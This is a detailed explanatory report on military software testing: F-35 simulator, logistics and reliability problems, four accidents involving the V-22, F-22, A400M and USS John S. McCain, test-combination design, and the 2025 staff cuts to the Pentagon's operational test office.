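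Smaller releases do have one advantage for both, which is that faults are easier to trace. If a version with 20 changes breaks an old function, the cause could be any one of the changes or any of the 190 pairs. With five changes, there are only ten pairs. But four releases of five changes require four rounds of regression tests instead of one. Developers who can run those tests automatically and with few resources gain from releasing more often. If the tests need scarce aircraft and pilots, more frequent releases may just mean less testing for each version.

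DOT&E warned in its fiscal 2024 report that frequent F-35 updates were stretching the teams that test resistance to cyberattacks, and that some capabilities would reach the field without full testing. The next year, the program carried out only three of nine planned cyber tests, mainly because the test team had lost staff.

More test capacity is therefore at least as important as a faster schedule. The program has redirected more than $100 million in fees that Lockheed failed to earn for on-time delivery to expanding its software laboratories. GAO also recommended greater use of "digital twins," detailed computer models of the aircraft on which developers can test changes. The Pentagon said in February 2026 that it planned to do this. Such models could make it much cheaper to repeat old tests, but engineers would have to check them against real flights, as with missile defense simulations.

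Masiello's fixed release dates could help if developers hold back any function that is not ready and release the rest. But the program might put the date ahead of the tests, as the Army did when it bought the Sergeant York. The F-35 program would need a rule delaying any new function to the next release if it breaks an old one.

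## Late simulators and unreliable records: the F-35's support systems

The F-35's testers and mechanics depend on two large software systems outside the aircraft. One is a combat simulator for missions that pilots cannot fly realistically on a test range. The other is a logistics system that tracks parts and repairs and supplies much of the data for the jet's reliability statistics. Both were years late. Faults in the logistics system have also grounded usable jets and left software failures out of the statistics.

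### Missions that no range can reproduce

Test ranges in Nevada and California have transmitters that imitate the radars of surface-to-air missile sites, but they lack some of the modern threats the F-35 may face. The initial operational test therefore included 64 trials in the Joint Simulation Environment, a simulator at a naval air station in Maryland. According to DOT&E, pilots defended against cruise missiles in 22 of these trials and against enemy aircraft in 11. In the other 31, they attacked enemy aircraft, ground targets and air defenses. The rest of the test consisted mainly of 89 missions and 75 weapon trials in the open air.

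Pilots sit in mock cockpits connected to "F-35-in-a-box," a software model of the jet, and fight simulated enemies. Before the results can count, engineers have to verify that the simulator works as designed and validate it by comparing it with reality. The military's test agencies then accredit it, which means they formally accept it for a particular use.

Suppose a real F-35 on a range detects a radar site from 100 kilometers away, but the simulated jet detects it from 130. Flying at 250 meters per second, the simulated pilot gets two extra minutes to plan an attack and may survive a mission that would have killed a real pilot.

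To find such errors, engineers need detailed recordings of real flights. The ranges use a system called Open-Air Battle Shaping, which calculates the result of each simulated shot during a mission and removes aircraft that would have been destroyed. Douglas Schmidt (2024), then director of the operational test office, told Congress that data from this system were essential for validating the simulator. However, the F-35 program has repeatedly been late to install the equipment on its test jets.

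As in missile defense, recorded flights can check a simulator only under conditions similar to those flown. If no test range has a particular missile system, engineers must rely on intelligence about that system and on how well the simulator reproduced other threats.

### Six years behind schedule

The program first planned to use a different simulator, the Verification Simulation. It was supposed to let testers pit large formations of F-35s against dense defenses, and to replace the flight tests that *Pentagon Tester Warns Against F-35 Block Buy*, an article by the watchdog group POGO, called the hardest and most expensive. An early DOT&E report warned of a significant risk that the program would fail to finish the simulator or show that it represented the F-35 faithfully. The program eventually abandoned the Verification Simulation, and a government-led team built the Joint Simulation Environment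 instead.

The new simulator was originally due in 2017, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Military Training Nears Leap In Simulation Capability*. The 64 trials were later scheduled to end in September 2020. Defense Daily's *F-35 Completes Joint Simulation Environment Testing* reported that pilots completed them on September 21, 2023.

Officials had accredited the simulator only three weeks earlier, and with limitations. It still had 65 known deficiencies, including some in its models of the F-35, the battlefield and enemy weapons. DOT&E reviewed the workarounds and judged that the trials would be adequate.

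The safeguards partly worked, in that the operational test office would not approve the trials until the simulator was accredited, and the Pentagon did not approve full-rate production until after the trials. But Lockheed kept building jets in the meantime. By the end of September 2023 it had produced 628 for the US services, about three-quarters of the number they had two years later. The trials could still influence upgrades and tactics, but they came too late to affect the design of most of the fleet.

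The delay also meant that the trials used old software. The simulated jet matched version 30R02, which testers had flown in the open air from December 2018, while squadrons already had 30R07. Using the older version made the simulated trials easier to combine with the earlier flights, but the results were for software several updates out of date.

DOT&E's full report on the initial test is classified. A redacted copy described guns that did not shoot straight, poor reliability and unresolved concerns about cyber defenses, according to Bloomberg Law's *Declassified F-35 Report Details Reliability and Security Woes* (2024).

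The next simulated trials are supposed to cover 30R08, the latest software for jets with the older computers. Engineers began adding it to the simulator in August 2024. DOT&E then expected accreditation in fiscal 2026, but in its next annual report it moved the date to early fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. A second site, in Nevada, would follow by September 2027. The program had plans to fund only two more versions of the simulated jet after that, but DOT&E wants one for every release of new combat functions. The program office says it will order more once its upgrade plan is firmer.

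Pilots may use the simulator for training before it is accredited for tests. The Navy has also used it to develop tactics for F-35s flying with uncrewed aircraft, according to Naval Aviation News' *F-35 Pilots, Navy Collaborative Combat Aircraft Hone Tactics in Joint Simulation Environment* (2026). These uses make validation more important, because an error in an enemy missile model could teach pilots the wrong tactics as well as distort a test.

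### Grounded by a missing record

The logistics system, the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS), has more than 65 applications, which were supposed to handle maintenance, spare parts, mission planning and training in one place. Pilots carry flight and maintenance data to and from the jet on a portable memory device called the "brick." A squadron's server processes the data and sends them through a national hub to a central computer that Lockheed owns.

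GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020) describes how electronic parts records affected F-35s at five American bases. Certain parts have a record that includes how many hours remain before mechanics must replace them. Under F-35 policy, a jet was ready to fly only if ALIS had a record for each of these parts. If a record was missing or corrupt, ALIS marked the jet as grounded, even when mechanics knew the part was safe and correctly installed.

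Such a rule can ground many jets even if nearly all the records are right. Suppose a jet has 500 tracked parts and each record has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong. The chance of at least one bad record is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39 percent.

The real error rate was sometimes far higher. At one base, 213 of the 263 spare parts received in June 2018 arrived without an electronic record. Nextgov's *Sustainment issues plague F-35's logistics IT backbone* (2020) reports that the Pentagon spent $303 million between 2015 and 2018 on labor to bring spare parts up to the contract's standard.

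Squadrons could ask the contractor to correct a record, but an answer sometimes took months. They could instead fly the jet anyway, and at one base commanders commonly accepted jets with more than 20 missing or inaccurate records. This kept jets in use but taught people to ignore warnings that might be genuine. Many squadrons kept their own spreadsheets because they did not trust ALIS. One base estimated that its staff spent 5,000 to 10,000 hours a year tracking information by hand, and users at another worried they might overlook something critical.

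The few bases that measured the lost time got very different results. One reported that ALIS problems had grounded its jets for 16,221 hours in a year, or 2 percent of the possible time, the equivalent of nearly two jets standing idle all year. Another base put the loss at 0.5 percent, and a third at 9 percent. At least the 2 percent and 0.5 percent figures understated the whole problem, because they left out jets that flew only because somebody had worked around ALIS.

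Nobody could calculate how much ALIS affected readiness across the whole fleet. When ALIS grounded a jet, the lost time was recorded under "supply" or "maintenance," as if the jet needed a part or a repair. GAO concluded that this masked the effect of ALIS. In February 2022 the Pentagon still had not set up a way to measure it, according to Defense Daily (2022).

The tests of ALIS had a similar gap because the Pentagon had never defined how well the system should perform, although GAO had recommended doing so in 2014. Testers therefore checked mainly whether each new version was better than the last, for example by timing how long a screen took to load. A slightly faster version could pass and still be too slow or inaccurate for a squadron.

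### The slow move to ODIN

In January 2020 the Pentagon announced a replacement, the Operational Data Integrated Network (ODIN). *Pentagon announces replacement for F-35's ALIS* (Host, 2020) described it as a cloud-based system that would greatly reduce the work of mechanics and administrators. The program first expected to deliver it in 2022.

The program started with the hardware, and by January 2022 it had installed 14 sets of smaller, lighter servers that could run the old ALIS software until the new software was ready. The start of software deliveries slipped to 2025, according to Defense Daily's *Start of F-35 ODIN Software Fielding to Squadrons Delayed Until 2025*.

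The program had planned to move ALIS to the new servers in one large update without adding functions. By 2024 it had switched to smaller releases every six months, which would also add functions that users had long requested. Each release takes about 18 months to develop, so the program would have three in development at once. A fault in shared code may then need fixing in all three. In February 2026 Lockheed was still working on the transition under a new $47.6 million order, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin to handle logistics and mission planning software for F-35* (2026).

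Faster servers and better screens should help mechanics, but they won't correct a wrong parts record. DOT&E has repeatedly called for rigorous tests of the data during the move from ALIS to ODIN, because the errors that made people distrust ALIS could otherwise carry over.

### Failures that nobody records

When an F-35's mission systems become unstable in flight, the pilot may have to reset them. The services' policy is to rely on automatic recording, but ALIS cannot log resets automatically. Pilots can enter them by hand but rarely do because the process is cumbersome. Contractor engineers can identify resets with proprietary tools, but the official reliability figures come from the maintenance records, which omit most resets.

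DOT&E's figures for the three months to May 2023 show the jets' average flight time between critical failures. A critical failure makes the jet unsafe to fly or prevents it from completing one of its missions.

| Variant | Required hours | Recorded hours |
|---|---|---|
| F-35A (Air Force) | 20 | 10.5 |
| F-35B (Marine Corps) | 12 | 11.1 |
| F-35C (aircraft carriers) | 14 | 9.6 |

The F-35B seems close to meeting its requirement. Its recorded figure means about 90 critical failures in 1,000 flight hours. If, to take a hypothetical number, another 30 resets in those hours were serious enough to count but nobody logged them, the true figure would be 1,000 ÷ 120, or 8.3 hours between critical failures. Not every reset would qualify, but omitting those that do always makes the jet look more reliable than it is. Even with so many resets missing, the most frequent contributor to critical failures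 was troubleshooting, a category that includes software instability.

A shortage of parts distorts the figures in the same direction. F-35s often fly with broken components while squadrons wait for replacements, and a broken component cannot fail again. If a part lasts 100 flight hours on average and mechanics replace it immediately, it fails about ten times in 1,000 hours. If the jet flies another 100 hours before each replacement arrives, the part fails only about five times. It then looks twice as reliable, even though it was broken for half of the jet's flight hours.

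Some faults go uncounted because they occur before takeoff. Michael Gilmore (2016), who then directed the operational test office, reported that over 30 test flights with a new software version, crews had to switch systems off and on 27 times between startup and takeoff, and sometimes shut down the whole jet. The software seemed more stable in flight than the previous version. But the program did not track startup faults the way it tracked faults in flight, so nobody knew whether startup had improved.

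The remedy is fairly simple in principle, since the jet already monitors its own condition. DOT&E has recommended in every annual report since fiscal 2022 that the jet also detect resets and log them in the maintenance records.

### Cyber tests postponed

Missing tests can also make a system look better. Testers carried out only three of the nine cyber tests planned for fiscal 2025, mainly because of staff losses, but also because the program office's funding priorities limited the opportunities. The other six moved to fiscal 2026. Testers had postponed other cyber tests in 2023 and 2024, partly because they lacked suitable equipment to test.

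A simulated cyberattack can damage the software it targets, so the F-35 program gives testers only permanently grounded jets. Developers also use these jets, which limits how aggressive the testers can be. The program has set aside a retired test jet for cyber tests, but its transfer was late.

According to Gilmore, in 2016 the program office and Lockheed were reluctant to allow tests on the central ALIS computer because the tests might disrupt it. The worry was reasonable, because there was only one such computer and all F-35 data passed through it. A successful attack on it could therefore have affected every squadron.

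The program did support tests of each major ALIS update, and in fiscal 2023 testers confirmed that it had fixed 12 weaknesses. But the three tests in fiscal 2025 found new weaknesses, so the six postponed tests might well have found more.

### Why fewer jets are ready

GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) reports that American F-35s could fly at least one of their missions 67 percent of the time in fiscal 2021, but only 44 percent in fiscal 2025. The share of time they could fly all of their missions fell from 38 to 25 percent. The fleet grew from about 450 jets to more than 800 over the same period, but the number ready for at least one mission rose by only about 50, from about 300 (67 percent of 450) to about 350 (44 percent of 800). These counts are approximate because the rates exclude jets that squadrons have sent away for major repairs.

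Besides the new jets with unfinished software, Air Force officials blamed scarce parts and corrosion work for the decline in fiscal 2025. The new jets cannot explain most of the fall since 2021. If all 158 of them had been unready all year, the rate for the other jets would have been

0.44 × 812 ÷ (812 − 158) ≈ 55 percent,

still 12 points below the rate in 2021. The true effect was probably smaller, because many of the 158 arrived during the year and some may have counted as ready for a mission.

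Parts and repairs explain more of the F-35's low availability. In fiscal 2023, before any of the new jets arrived, F-35s spent 27 percent of their time waiting for parts and 15 percent in maintenance. In 2024, the program office found in its own review that it had underestimated how many spare parts the fleet would need, and that repair depots were too slow. Suppliers could not make enough of some important parts, such as the canopy over the cockpit. DOT&E concluded that more spares would improve availability the most in the near term.

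However, the statistics don't clearly separate ALIS faults from parts shortages. Some jets officially waiting for parts may only have been waiting for records. The losses that bases reported to GAO were mostly 2 percent or less, which suggests that this was a much smaller problem than the parts shortage itself.

Poor records can also worsen a real shortage. GAO found that the Pentagon did not know how many F-35 parts it had bought or where they all were. *Pentagon can't track millions of F-35 spare parts, watchdog finds* (Peck, 2026) reported in November that the problem persisted. The program office wants an extra $13.7 billion through fiscal 2031, including $7.3 billion for spare parts and repair materials. Without an accurate inventory, it may buy parts it already owns.

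From 2020 to 2023, Lockheed could earn contract fees if enough jets were ready for all their missions. Each quarter, the program office and Lockheed adjusted the measured rate for problems outside Lockheed's control, such as delays by the military. The adjustments appeared to follow the contract, but they moved Lockheed into a higher payment band in 19 of 39 cases. Lockheed received more than $55 million, while GAO estimated that it would have earned roughly $30 million on the unadjusted rates. It may be fair not to penalize a contractor for the military's delays, but commanders cannot use the adjusted rate to judge how many jets can fly.

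The program office has objected that DOT&E's reports pay too little attention to its repairs. It said in Defense Daily's *F-35 Program Says It Has ‘Eliminated’ More Than 20 ‘Readiness Degraders’* that it had removed more than 20 causes of poor readiness in a year. It now aims, by 2030, to have jets ready for at least one of their missions 80 percent of the time and for all of them 65 percent of the time. Its officials told GAO that the rates would probably get worse before they improved.

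## Changes, data files and displays that testing missed: four cases in aircraft and ships

Testers caught many of the F-35's software faults, though late. In the four cases below, crews discovered the problem first, because nobody had tested the combination of equipment, data or people that exposed it. Three of the accidents were fatal, killing 18 people in total.

### V-22 Osprey: a leak and a reset button

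The V-22 Osprey is a transport aircraft with a large rotor at each wingtip. The rotors point upward for takeoff and landing, like a helicopter's, and tilt forward to act as propellers while cruising. On the evening of December 11, 2000, a Marine Corps Osprey was returning to its base in North Carolina when a titanium hydraulic line in the left engine housing burst. A bundle of wires had rubbed against the line and weakened it. Hydraulic pressure sets the angle of the rotor blades, which controls their thrust.

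The reset button for the flight controls lit up, and the crew pressed it, as the manual instructed. According to *Hydraulic, Software Failures Downed Osprey, Marines Say* (Gerry Gilmore, 2001), an official Pentagon news story, a software flaw then caused large, rapid changes in the angle of the blades. The aircraft sped up and slowed down with each press. The crew pressed the button eight to ten times, according to a news report archived by the Federation of American Scientists. The Osprey stalled and crashed 30 seconds after the hydraulic line burst, killing all four Marines on board. Major General Martin Berndt, who presented the Marine Corps investigation in a briefing shown in CNN's *Military Investigation Finds Faulty Construction of V-22 Osprey* (2001), said the crew had reacted correctly and were not at fault.

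The Panel to Review the V-22 Program, appointed by the Secretary of Defense, explained that valves normally switch the controls to a backup hydraulic system. This leak was worse than most because the line burst in the short stretch between the valves and the left rotor's controls, where the backup could not fully replace it. The left rotor still worked but responded more slowly than the right one. When the software changed the angle of the blades, the left rotor presumably lagged behind, so the thrust became uneven.

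Simulations had shown that pilots could fly the Osprey with such a leak, and pilots practiced doing so. Boeing, which led the flight control work, had a test rig that connected the software to hydraulics under simulated flight loads, but Boeing had never tested the software with this particular leak. In 1996 engineers had checked a number of failure scenarios only by analysis, not on the rig. The rig also had limited provision for a pilot, so it was poorly suited to finding a fault that appeared only when someone pressed a button.

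A similar leak during the operational test in February 2000 did not reveal the fault either. It happened just after takeoff, and the pilot landed on the same runway before he had time to press reset. Mechanics replaced the line and the aircraft returned to service.

Simulating a burst in that stretch of line on the rig, and having a pilot follow the emergency procedure and press the button more than once, would have exposed the fault. Berndt said there had been no earlier sign that the software would malfunction. That is a fair defense regarding the flaw itself, but the combination was foreseeable. CBS News' *Marines Knew Of Osprey Flaw* reported that the Marines had known since June 1999 of wires rubbing on hydraulic lines, and that inspectors found rubbing on all eight remaining Ospreys. Leaks had been the largest source of problems in the operational test, according to the Los Angeles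 Times' *Osprey Had Record of Mechanical Malfunction*.

The manual made the reset almost certain whenever the leak occurred, so an engineer who treated the two as unrelated would have wrongly expected them to almost never coincide. After the crash, Boeing began trying out all the flight-control emergency procedures with a pilot in the simulation.

### F-22: crossing 180 degrees of longitude

In February 2007, twelve F-22 fighters left Hawaii for Okinawa, Japan, on the aircraft's first overseas deployment. Their navigation and communications systems failed as they crossed the International Date Line, according to Government Executive's *Raptor’s Roost* (2007). The pilots tried restarting the systems, but it did not help, so they followed their tanker aircraft back to Hawaii. (Accounts give the date as February 10 or 11, probably because the date changes at the line.)

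The Air Force confirmed a software problem in the navigation system but told FlightGlobal it would not discuss details for security reasons. *Software issues force Raptors to turn back* (Cole, 2007) quotes the service as calling the problem "a minor issue." Don Shepperd, a retired Air Force general, gave a much more alarming account on CNN. In a transcript published by Defense Industry Daily, he says that all the jets' systems failed. Engadget's *F-22 Raptors' systems crash mid-flight over Pacific* reported that he also thought bad weather on the approach to Hawaii could have caused real trouble. The extent of the failure is uncertain, but losing navigation over the Pacific is more than a minor issue.

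The likely trigger was the change in longitude, not the change of date, according to iTnews' *Stealth fighters hit by software crash*. Longitude runs up to 180 degrees west and then continues from 180 degrees east. Suppose the software stores west as a negative number. A jet flying west across the line might report −179.99 degrees and, a moment later, +179.99. It has moved 0.02 degrees, about 2 kilometers at the equator, but simple subtraction gives

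179.99 − (−179.99) = 359.98 degrees,

which is almost a full circle around the Earth. Any function that used this number to calculate speed or distance would get an absurd result, and could stop working if its programmers had not allowed for one. The correction is to subtract 360 whenever the difference is greater than 180, which gives −0.02. The Air Force did not publish the faulty code, so the actual mistake may have been different.

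A restart ran the same software in nearly the same place. Lockheed Martin sent a correction to Hawaii. Ten of the jets reached Okinawa on February 17 and 18, according to the Air Force's account, *Raptors arrive at Kadena* (Johnson, 2007).

A tester could have found the fault on the ground by feeding the navigation software a simulated flight across the line in each direction. This was the easiest of the four failures to foresee, because any programmer can see that longitude jumps at 180 degrees and the Air Force could expect to send the fighter across the Pacific. The squadron had recently deployed to Alaska, but jets from its base in Virginia can get there without crossing the line. It is unclear whether anybody had simulated a crossing. If somebody had, with an earlier version of the software, a later change may have introduced the fault.

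### A400M: three engines without their data

On May 9, 2015, an Airbus A400M, a military transport with four propeller engines, crashed near Seville, Spain, on a test flight before delivery to Turkey. Three engines had stopped responding to the pilots, and four of the six people on board died. The problem was that data the engine software needed were missing. The software itself had no known bugs, Fortune (2015) reported, citing the German newspaper Handelsblatt.

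Each engine's computer needs that engine's own calibration data to interpret measurements of torque, the twisting force that turns the propeller. The Spanish military's accident report is confidential, but Hepher (2017) described extracts from it in *Airbus knew of software vulnerability before A400M crash*. Airbus workers had tried to install the engine software, but the installation failed and erased the data for three engines. They loaded the software again, but this did not restore the data files.

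The crew could not have known about the problem before takeoff. The aircraft gave no cockpit alert on the ground, and the first warning came at 120 meters, according to The Irish Times' *Spain plane crash may have been due to missing data*. Three engines then stuck at high power. Air traffic controllers had told the crew to stay at 1,500 feet, so the pilots reduced thrust. Those three engines dropped to idle and stayed there, leaving the heavy aircraft with only one working engine. Some experts thought the pilots should have ignored the controllers and climbed before changing the power. But investigators found that the pilots had no training for this situation and that the aircraft's troubleshooting system did not help.

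Freezing the power is a sensible response when one engine has a fault, because the other three can keep the aircraft flying. A person familiar with the project said nobody had imagined the problem affecting three engines. If each engine independently had a one in 1,000 chance of losing its data, a figure chosen for illustration, the chance of losing the data for at least three would be about

4 × 0.001³ = one in 250 million.

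But workers loaded the software for all the engines through the same process. If that process failed on one aircraft in 1,000, and the failure usually affected several engines, the risk would be close to one in 1,000.

Two simple tests would have helped. After each installation, technicians could have read the data back from every engine and compared them with the correct files. Before the aircraft entered service, engineers could have deliberately interrupted an installation to see whether anybody got a warning before takeoff. Laboratory tests that use the correct files reveal little about an aircraft that leaves the factory without them. The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional group, points out more generally that safety depends on a system's data, including its configuration data, as well as its hardware and software.

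The general danger was foreseeable. In October 2014 the engine makers warned Airbus and the European Aviation Safety Agency that installation errors could erase engine data and that technicians might get no warning before takeoff. They had human error in mind, whereas the installation before the crash failed for technical reasons. The investigators still thought the warning should have led to a fuller analysis of the risks. Regulators had reviewed the late cockpit warning in 2014 and accepted it, reasoning that a failure was unlikely and that the installation procedure included extra checks.

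Airbus and the engine makers also disagreed about whose staff should have installed the software. Airbus said it had authority under military rules, while the engine makers said the job was theirs under civil rules. The dispute suggests that responsibility for the data was unclear.

### USS John S. McCain: who has the steering?

Early on August 21, 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of the tanker Alnic MC in crowded waters near Singapore. The collision killed ten sailors and injured 48. The helmsman believed he had lost steering, but it was working the whole time and another station had control of it.

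Sailors steered the McCain and controlled its propellers through touch screens at several stations. About an hour before the collision, the captain switched the steering to a backup mode. *Machine Failing* reports that he had grown used to this mode partly because he could not understand some of the automatic functions. The mode removed a safeguard that prevented one station from taking over the steering without the other's agreement. While moving control of the propellers to a neighboring station, the lee helm, the crew unintentionally moved the steering there too.

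The confusion then made things worse, as the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes in *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight*. The two throttles did not match, so the propellers pushed unevenly, and sailors at a third station, in the stern, briefly turned the rudder to port. These errors, together with the helmsman's inability to hold the course, put the ship in front of the tanker.

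The Navy emphasized the crew's mistakes and dismissed the ship's top officers. The Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* lists failures by leaders and watchstanders, beginning with the decision to move control of the propellers in a congested waterway. The Navy also faulted the equipment. The Diplomat's *US Navy Reports on Collisions in Pacific* (2017) summarized the Navy's findings as confusion, ignorance of the equipment and poor control design.

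The safety board (NTSB) criticized the design more directly. In findings that PassageMaker reprinted, it concluded that the touch screens had made the operators' errors more likely, and that the written procedures did not explain how to transfer control between stations. In its formal statement of probable cause, the board blamed the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. It listed the backup mode and the crew's errors as contributing factors. Riviera, a shipping news site, went further than the board and named the touch screens as the cause.

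The board's account is more useful for preventing another collision, because replacing the captain doesn't help the next crew if they have the same screens and instructions. But better training might have prevented this accident without any redesign.

The system would probably have passed a technical test, since the steering moved between stations as the backup mode allowed. To expose the problem, testers needed to put an ordinary crew in a ship simulator, in heavy traffic and with the backup mode on. They could have told the crew to move control of the propellers and then asked each sailor which station controlled the steering.

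The danger of confusion was foreseeable, although the exact chain of errors became clear only afterwards. Sailors regularly disabled the touch screens to avoid moving the rudder by accident, and the Navy had not consulted its own experts on how people use equipment. According to gCaptain, the system had operated for years without a major incident because crews found ways around its flaws. Its safety record therefore made the design look safer than it was. In 2019 the Navy announced that it would add physical throttles, whose position sailors can see and feel.

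### Choosing which combinations to test

Each of these tests is easy to identify after the accident, but beforehand it would have been one of far too many to run. Missile defense testing has the same problem, because there are too many possible attacks to test them all. Twenty conditions that can each be present or absent make 1,048,576 (2²⁰) combinations.

Testers can cover much of this ground by making sure that every *pair* of conditions occurs in some test. With three conditions there are eight combinations, but four tests are enough to cover the pairs:

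| Test | Hydraulic leak | Reset pressed | Crosswind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No |

Any two columns contain all four possibilities: neither condition, both, only the first, and only the second. For 20 conditions, eight well-chosen tests are enough to cover every pair this way. Test 4 has the combination that brought down the Osprey. The method may miss accidents that require three or more conditions at once, as the McCain's did. It also works only if someone lists the right conditions, and "failed software installation" is easy to leave out of a list of engine faults.

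Testers therefore also use judgment. They look for places where a number jumps or reaches its limit, and they test each failure together with the actions the manual prescribes for it. They give priority to combinations that could kill people, even unlikely ones, and to anything that has already caused a near miss.

Money and time also affect which tests are run. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2001) found that the V-22 program, to get back on budget and schedule, had cut one set of flight-control tests from 103 conditions to 49, of which pilots flew 33. The 16 they skipped were all at 80 knots or less with heavy loads. These tests included work on vortex ring state, in which a rotor descends into its own disturbed air and loses lift. In April 2000, eight months before the crash in North Carolina, a V-22 entered this state while descending at more than 2,000 feet per minute, rolled over and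 killed 19 Marines.

The Osprey's manual warned pilots not to descend faster than 800 feet per minute at low speed. Test pilots had descended at up to 1,700 without trouble, and the operational testers said they could work within the limit, so the Navy did not test further. That was reasonable if pilots always obeyed the limit, but in a simulator, an Osprey in level flight could reach a descent rate of 3,000 feet per minute within three seconds. When test pilots resumed testing after the April crash, they entered vortex ring state seven times, at descent rates from 2,600 to 3,900 feet per minute, and found that the Osprey gave less warning than most helicopters.

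## How test results fail to reach decision-makers

The officials who approve production may not hear about a serious fault even when testers find one. A result usually goes from the test range to the military service's test agency, then to the service's headquarters, then to the Secretary of Defense and Congress. At each step someone shortens it, and that person may want the weapon to go ahead. Secrecy rules can also keep a result from being passed on, and an understaffed test office may never produce one.

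### "Less than planned"

In the 1980s, the Pentagon summarized operational tests for Congress in Congressional Data Sheets. In September 1984, Connor, the GAO official who testified on the Sergeant York, told the Senate that the Army's sheets left out limits on the testing and some faults that affected safety.

His example was the durability and reliability test, in which the gun had covered less than 300 of a planned 4,000 miles. In the data sheet, the Army wrote only that there had been fewer test events than planned, which would also have been true if the gun had covered 3,900 miles. The Army also left out the reason for the shortfall. Subsystems had failed repeatedly, so the shortfall was itself evidence of poor reliability.

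Connor put part of the blame on how the Army divided the work, and he did not accuse anyone of leaving out the facts on purpose. Several groups tested and evaluated the same weapon and reported separately, and nobody had to work out what the results meant together. Suppose one group finds that a gun works 80 percent of the time, another that it detects 80 percent of targets when working, and a third that it hits 80 percent of those it detects. Each figure may look acceptable, but the gun will hit only about half of the targets (0.8³ ≈ 51 percent).

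The Army responded with a pilot program in which its Operational Test and Evaluation Agency would combine the results into one evaluation. Connor expected this to give officials better information. But a year later, the agency acknowledged the limitations of the pass mark for the Sergeant York's mock battles, and the Army secretariat left those limitations out of the official evaluation.

A warning can also reach decision-makers and change nothing. Years before the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, operational testers had found that the system might mistake an aircraft for a missile, and Hawley had warned the Army about relying on automation.

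### What makes a tester independent

Test evaluators are independent if nobody with a stake in the weapon can choose their director, cut their budget, narrow their tests or edit their reports. The 1983 law strongly protects the operational test office in some of these respects, since the president appoints its director and Congress gets its reports unedited.

The office also has to approve test plans. In fiscal 2025, DOT&E approved 87 individual plans and rejected one, which lacked the resources to validate simulations. It often attaches conditions to its approvals, such as covering arctic and tropical environments, so the high approval rate doesn't necessarily mean the office is lenient.

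The office has less protection for its money and staff. The Secretary prepares its budget request and can reduce its workforce. He can also temporarily fill a vacancy in the director's post with someone he chooses. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth picked Carroll Quade, the Navy's deputy for test and evaluation, to perform the director's duties. Quade was still doing so in March 2026.

The military services, not the office, carry out most of the tests. Their testers "ultimately answer to the service," Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center, a think tank, said in Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* He argued that service leaders want weapons in use quickly, partly because they hope for jobs with contractors after they retire. This is hard to prove, but even without corruption, an officer whose promotion depends on superiors who support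 a weapon has a reason to play down its faults.

### Different verdicts and the case against the office

The effect of an evaluator's independence on the verdict is hard to measure because two evaluators seldom judge the same evidence. In the Sergeant York tests of 1984, Ford reported that the gun had met 18 of 26 specifications. The gun passed only five of the ten checks in the government's part of the test, which covered other things, such as performance against jamming. The mock battles of 1985 are better evidence because the operational test office and the Army secretariat reviewed the same data and reached opposite conclusions about whether the gun was good enough.

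From fiscal 2016 to 2024, DOT&E judged 89 of 167 weapons and other systems (53 percent) effective and 77 of 159 (48 percent) suitable. In fiscal 2025 it judged only four of 11 effective and three of 13 suitable. The fall in effectiveness could easily be chance, because if the true rate were still 53 percent, four or fewer out of 11 would happen about one time in five.

These figures do not show whether the office is too strict. It may have found real faults in almost half of the systems, or it may have set the standard too high. The second explanation is reasonable, because people will blame the office if a bad weapon reaches the troops but seldom if a good one arrives late, so it has a reason to ask for one more test. However, the Secretary can still buy a weapon that the office has judged ineffective.

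The other common complaints are that the office delays programs and repeats the services' work. An early draft of the defense authorization bill for fiscal 2015 would have required the office to avoid unnecessarily slowing programs or raising their costs, but the provision failed. According to Responsible Statecraft, independent assessments have found that testing does not cause undue delay or expense.

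Some delay comes from involving testers too late. In December 2025, GAO recommended that programs involve them from the start and test in repeated rounds. The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. Some of the duplication is deliberate, so that the office doesn't have to rely on summaries like the Army's data sheet.

### The staff cuts of May 2025

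On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that made it harder to field weapons quickly. He also ended the office's contractor support and estimated the savings at more than $300 million a year.

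Accounts of the earlier staff's size differ. A defense official quoted in Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) counted 82 civilians and 12 military personnel. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that GAO counted 126 authorized civilian positions, of which 106 were filled.

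Salaries can account for only a small part of the savings. If each of the 96 eliminated positions cost $250,000 a year, a figure chosen for illustration, cutting them would save $24 million. The rest would have to come from contractors and other spending.

The Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* argued that fielding faulty weapons would eventually cost far more than cutting the Pentagon's test office could save. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, called the cuts "dangerous" in a letter covered by Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025). They said the cuts put oversight of about $74.5 billion at risk.

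GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit of the reorganization, breaks down the civilian positions by area:

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
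| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The first column adds up to less than 126, so GAO's two counts probably cover different groups. The office seems to have recovered some positions by January 2026. But 45 is the sum of the 30 civilians and 15 military personnel Hegseth allowed, so the last column may include military staff even though GAO labels it civilian.

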